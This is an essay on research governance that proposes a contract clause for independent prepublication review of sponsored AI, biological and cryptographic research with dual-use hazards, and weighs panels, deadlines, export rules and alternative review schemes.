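1. This clause covers a manuscript, program, dataset or set of model weights only if its release would give others practical help, beyond what is already public, to (a) defeat the safeguards of AI models from several developers, (b) make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or (c) attack encryption or software on which the public depends. Nobody may add to this list during the project.
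2. The authors send covered material to a review panel before release. Anyone else on the project, including the sponsor's staff, may alert the panel by naming the listed hazard and the passages that create it. An alert does not by itself delay release.
3. The university appoints three panel members before the project starts. At least two work elsewhere, at least one is an expert in the hazard, and none has worked for the sponsor or taken its money in the past three years. The sponsor pays the panel's costs to the university in advance.
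4. The panel decides within 30 days of receiving the material. It may extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it gives the authors written reasons. If it has not decided by then, the authors may release everything.
5. The panel must choose the mildest measure that would work. It may first have the authors warn whoever can repair the problem and wait for the repair, within the time allowed above. If that is not enough, it may withhold particular passages or files, or allow access to them only for vetted applicants, through an organisation the sponsor does not control. It may not change conclusions or stop the paper as a whole. Every restriction ends after 12 months unless a new panel renews it.
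6. The authors may appeal to three people who took no part in the decision. If they do not rule within 14 days, the restriction ends.
7. The university publishes a log of each restriction. An entry gives the hazard, the kind of material withheld, the panel's names, the end date and who alerted the panel. The university may hold an entry back for up to 60 days if the entry itself would help an attacker.
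8. The panel may not delay the submission or examination of a thesis. Withheld details go into an annex that only the examiners read.
9. The sponsor may not alert or advise the panel about a finding on the safety or performance of its own products. The authors may warn users, regulators and the public of a danger at any time.
10. These terms bind subcontractors and survive termination. If the sponsor stops paying, the researchers keep their results and may publish them under this clause.

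The log and the fresh appeal panel follow a proposal by Navaie (2026) in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The rule that a paper is released if the panel does not respond in time comes from ordinary contracts. Its drawback is that a panel is most likely to be late with the hardest papers. But without the rule, an overworked panel could hold a paper indefinitely, as the lack of NIH guidance has held up virus research. A university can reduce the risk of late reviews by naming substitute members in advance.

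### Four hazardous results under the clause

Because the panel can restrict publication by withholding material, covered results fall outside the US export exemption until the panel clears them, and withheld files stay outside it. Results that are clearly off the list have a good claim to remain exempt, because the panel has no power over them. A cautious export lawyer might still worry that nobody knows what is on the list until the panel has ruled. If the panel could only advise, everything would probably stay exempt, but authors could ignore its advice.

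Suppose a group finds a method that defeats the safeguards of many AI models, and sends its paper to the panel on 1 March 2027. The panel has the group warn the developers. One developer needs longer than 31 March, so the panel extends the wait to 30 April, when the group publishes everything except a few working examples. The clause handles this case best. The paper becomes exempt when it is released, but the withheld examples do not. Foreign students could normally go on working, though the group would have no exemption to protect it from a letter like the one Anthropic received. If the group had instead voluntarily submitted the paper to a US agency for review, the paper would be exempt once released in line with that review, but a review that the contract required might not count as voluntary.

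For a biological design model, the panel could release the paper within days and put the weights under managed access. The paper would be exempt, but the weights would not be while access remained limited, even after review by a US agency that wanted the same limits. The panel would also have to review the training code and data, which could let others rebuild the model.

The clause suits an attack on widely used software if the maintainers can issue a patch within 60 days, but not an attack on an encryption standard, which may take years to replace. The panel could withhold the working details and renew that decision annually, but knowing that an attack exists would encourage others to look for it, and even a delayed log entry could reveal that. Losing the exemption would also matter most in this case, because a foreign student might need a licence to see code written in the student's own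 laboratory. The NSA would be the best-qualified government reviewer, but it might prefer that nobody repaired the flaw, and it could press for classification, which would end any prospect of open release. The panel could ask the agency for a technical opinion without giving it the decision.

Evidence that a product is dangerous does not go to the panel. The sponsor keeps its usual 30 days to check for its own confidential information, and the finding stays exempt because no safety restriction applies to it. A US agency would have no reason to review it, and giving one that right would recreate the heart institute's clause. Mixed findings are harder to handle. If the bug-finding model exposed a flaw in the sponsor's own network software, the authors could warn customers at once and send only the technical details to the panel. The sponsor would get those details to repair the flaw, as any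 other maintainer would, but could not ask for more time. The details would not be exempt until the panel cleared them.

### Can reviewers recognise a hazard?

The record in biology is discouraging. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the label "dual use" had not clearly identified which research needs more scrutiny. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled a manuscript that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term.

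A panel appointed for one project has an easier job than a journal editor because it knows from the start what the group is trying to build and has three hazards to look for. AI researchers also often recognise the risks in their own papers, but Happe and Cito found a gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. A duty to send the paper to someone for review would address that gap.

The closed list will miss hazards that nobody foresaw, as it would have missed the mousepox result. Adding "or any other serious harm" would catch more of them, but it would bring back the vagueness that Judge Greene criticised and give a worried sponsor room to argue. Updating the list for each new contract is slower but safer. The list also leaves out diffuse harms. Ezell and Richardson, who drew recommendations for AI laboratories from other dual-use fields, note that AI findings can add to catastrophic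 risk by increasing hype or worsening a race between developers. No panel could judge that in 30 days, and a sponsor with commercial motives would also claim that publication helps its rivals.

### Do contracts reach enough of the risky work?

Much hazardous AI research needs no sponsor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The estimate covers improvements in ability, not attacks, but a method for getting round safeguards may need even less computing. A department can buy eight chips with its own money, and a safety-review clause in a sponsor's contract would not apply to that work.

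Federal grant conditions have the opposite gap, since they do not cover privately funded research. They did not apply to the construction of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, because a US pharmaceutical company paid for it. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* reports that government now provides less than half of life science funding. A contract clause would have covered the horsepox project if a university had done the work under contract.

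Contracts matter most when the company supplies something scarce, such as an unreleased model, private data or large amounts of computing. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such a project, so withholding a detail from it does more good than withholding something a student could rediscover. But gifts, computing credits and second jobs fall outside these contracts, and nobody has counted how many hazardous AI papers come from sponsored projects. We can therefore conclude only that contracts cover some of the risky work.

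### Does delay reduce harm?

Sceptics can point out that disputed papers are published anyway. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, the disputes over the 1918 flu virus, bird flu and horsepox all ended with editors and advisers favouring publication.

Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, accept that nobody can fully control information, but argue that an obstacle may deter some people and slow others down, and that either would be a gain. They also reject the argument that published papers must be harmless because nobody has misused them yet, comparing it to someone in 2000 dismissing the danger of hijacked airliners.

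Published science has attracted the wrong readers at least once. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory, but its plan for a large attack came to nothing. The example shows that such people read journals, but it is weaker evidence for delaying publication, since a paper two months late is just as useful to someone planning over years.

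The draft clause ties any delay to a warning because a delay helps when someone uses it to fix a problem. Where no fix is possible, withholding a detail makes more sense than postponing the whole paper. Imperiale and Relman mention researchers who found a new botulinum toxin in a patient. Existing antisera apparently could not neutralise it, and the researchers voluntarily published without its genetic sequence.

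### Will sponsors abuse it?

The maker of Synthroid would have tried to alert the panel, but under the draft it could not have, because the study was about its own product. A claim that the study was wrong also would not have matched any listed hazard.

A sponsor could still raise a safety concern about a method it wanted to keep from competitors. It would have to identify a listed hazard and the relevant passages, and the panel could reject the concern. If a restriction followed, the log would record who had raised the concern. The log would not include rejected concerns, so a university could add an annual count of them, which would expose a sponsor that raised them repeatedly.

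Pressure that the clause doesn't cover is harder to stop. The sponsor can still end the contract or decline to renew it, and the authors know this when they decide what to write. A university hoping for a large donation may also choose agreeable panel members, which is one reason to require two from outside the university. Excluding the sponsor also has a drawback. When a paper describes an attack on the sponsor's own models, the sponsor may know better than anyone whether the attack still works, but the panel would have to find out without its advice.

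### What does openness lose?

In biology, safety review has so far affected very few papers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three had extra biosecurity review. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biological submissions as having dual-use potential between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. These figures are reassuring only if the reviewers looked carefully, and the survey of journals gives some reason to doubt that they did.

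AI research may be more vulnerable to lost openness because its results are so rarely checked independently. Navaie is coding a sample of papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None of the first ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie is the only coder, and with ten papers the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. If a panel withholds the code, even fewer people can check the result. Managed access reduces this loss only if sceptics can get access as easily as collaborators.

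The other drawback is that reviewers would flag some harmless papers by mistake. The number of these mistakes would depend mostly on how many papers they read.

### Hypothetical: 5,000 papers, ten of them hazardous

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose universities produce 5,000 AI papers under company contracts in a year, and ten are hazardous. Reviewers catch 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the others.

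If the reviewers read all 5,000 papers, they catch nine of the ten hazardous ones. They also flag 5% of the 4,990 harmless papers, about 250. Only 9 of the roughly 259 flagged papers, about 3%, are hazardous, so almost every group whose paper they hold has done nothing dangerous.

Suppose a narrow trigger like the closed list sends reviewers only 200 papers, including nine of the hazardous ones. They catch 90% of the nine, about eight, and wrongly flag 5% of the other 191, about ten. The hazardous share of flagged papers rises to about 46%.

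| Hypothetical arrangement | Papers read | Hazardous papers caught | Harmless papers flagged | Hazardous share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 5,000 | 9 | 250 | 3% |
| Review everything, with false alarms cut to 1% | 5,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Narrow trigger that passes on nine hazardous papers | 200 | 8 | 10 | 46% |
| Narrow trigger that passes on only five | 200 | 4.5 | 10 | 32% |

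The narrow trigger lets about one more hazardous paper through each year and spares about 240 harmless ones. It also improves accuracy more than a fivefold improvement in the reviewers' judgment would. The last row shows the risk if authors fail to recognise half the hazards or keep quiet about them. The flagged papers would still look like a sensible selection, but more than half of the dangerous ones would already be public. Nobody would see that from the panel's records, so a university would need to check a random sample of the papers that authors did not refer.

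Hazardous papers may be much rarer than one in 500. If they were as rare as the dual-use submissions that Nature's publisher identified, 5,000 papers would include about two, and if every paper were reviewed, less than 1% of those flagged would be hazardous. Hazardous papers are surely more common in some areas of AI, such as research on attack agents.

Broad review would also take a lot of time. RAND estimates that researchers need under 30 minutes to complete the first form in its procedure. For 5,000 papers, that could mean up to 2,500 hours, more than one person's working year, not counting the reviewers' time.

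### Published proposals

Most published proposals favour some review but disagree about who should make the final decision. RAND's 2025 paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* covers biosecurity research, including work on AI in biology, but not AI research in general. Under its framework, researchers answer up to 26 questions about benefits and risks across two forms. They score the likelihood and consequence of misuse from one to five each, and a grid matches the two scores to a recommendation. For example, a likelihood of three and a consequence of two leads to a recommendation to publish without the methods or sensitive data.

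RAND warns that the grid is crude for unlikely disasters because it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band. That is a serious limit for the hazards on the closed list, which are mostly unlikely and severe. RAND's leadership also makes the decision itself, and outside experts only advise. That is reasonable for an institute reviewing its own work with no sponsor involved, but a university with a paying sponsor has more reason to let someone else decide.

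Navaie's proposal, written for AI safety research, comes closest to the draft clause. It requires a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert to complete a five-part form covering who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do, what would reduce that harm, how much to release, and when to reconsider. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse to restrict publication. The levels of release range from fully public, through redaction and controlled access, to a delay until the risk falls.

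The procedure sets no deadline for the committee, so a case could remain undecided indefinitely. It also puts the lead researcher on the committee, whereas the draft has the authors argue their case from outside it. Both make the reviewers' names public, which makes the reviewers accountable but also lets a thief identify whose computers hold the withheld files.

Imperiale and Relman want a larger body of scientists, security specialists, policy experts and members of the public to decide what to restrict and who may see it. They think its members would probably all need security clearance. Clearance would give members access to intelligence agencies' knowledge, which the 1980 cryptography study group felt it lacked, but it would also slow appointments and exclude many foreign experts. Imperiale and Relman doubt that a government should hold the restricted material, because scientists abroad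 might not trust that government, and suggest scientific societies instead.

They mainly criticize the 1985 directive for offering only a choice between openness and classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* likewise objects that the directive does not allow redaction unless the government invokes export controls. A private contract can provide a middle course.

Others would review AI research for different purposes. Scher lists prepublication review among 28 ways that governments could verify an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Reviewers there would look for advances in AI capabilities, so they would stop many papers that the draft clause would not cover. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that do research themselves, calls for institutional dual-use review and proportionate limits on releasing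 exceptionally dangerous procedures, while protecting beneficial openness. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) looks to biosecurity for lessons, but cites the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act would restrict open-source publication as a sign of how contentious such limits are.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the clearest argument for leaving papers unrestricted. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, they propose that institutions be able to veto the transfer and deployment of research that could serve military or surveillance purposes, but not inquiry or publication. They reason that responsibility disappears when many people share it. In their model, each of six actors in a chain coordinates with probability 0.95, and the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. A veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model assumes that vetoes always work.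 Their distinction between publication and transfer also breaks down for AI, since posting a model's weights does both.

### Committees, funders, conferences and law

A university committee could review all hazardous work, including projects paid for by gifts, credits or the university itself, and it would keep the sponsor out. But its members would often be colleagues of the researchers under review, and *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that professional self-governance falls short in preserving biosecurity. Existing committees may also not see the relevant work. Imperiale and Relman cite a modelling study of deliberate contamination of the American milk supply. It involved no laboratory experiments, and biosafety committees rarely oversee research without them. Most AI research involves no laboratory experiments either. If a university did create a committee to review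 all hazardous work, the draft clause could name it as the panel and otherwise deal only with keeping the sponsor out.

Using an internal committee would not preserve the export exemption for withheld code. But the sponsor would have no contractual control over the paper, so the rest of the project would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

Funders can ask about hazards before the work begins, when the plan is easy to change, and can apply one rule to many universities. But their rules do not cover work they do not fund, and the 2026 biosecurity policy shows that a government funder can announce a rule long before anyone is ready to apply it. A company that sponsors research is also a funder, and the draft clause also starts early, requiring a panel before the project begins.

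Conferences review work from every source of funding, but only at a late stage and in large numbers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2023, its reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 papers (3.77%) for ethics review, and 396 ethics reviewers volunteered to examine them (NeurIPS, 2023). At the same rate, reviewers would have flagged more than 800 papers in 2025.

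Few of those flags concern the hazards discussed here. In the main part of the 2023 conference, reviewers marked 76 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, compared with 122 for discrimination, bias or fairness. FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had 45 flagged papers, most commonly because they did not mention ethics committee review. A conference could easily add a question about serious misuse, but authors who have already posted a preprint would answer it too late.

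Only a law could bind every researcher, with or without a sponsor, and in the United States it would face the same constitutional objection to prior restraint that defeated the heart institute. Governments have found it easier to deal with companies than with authors. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a voluntary scheme in which officials review the security risks of leading AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other large companies before release. The scheme covers models, not papers, and only the participating companies can see its rules. A university could not tell what the reviewers look for, how long they take or whether they can refuse, so it could not safely require their approval in a research contract.
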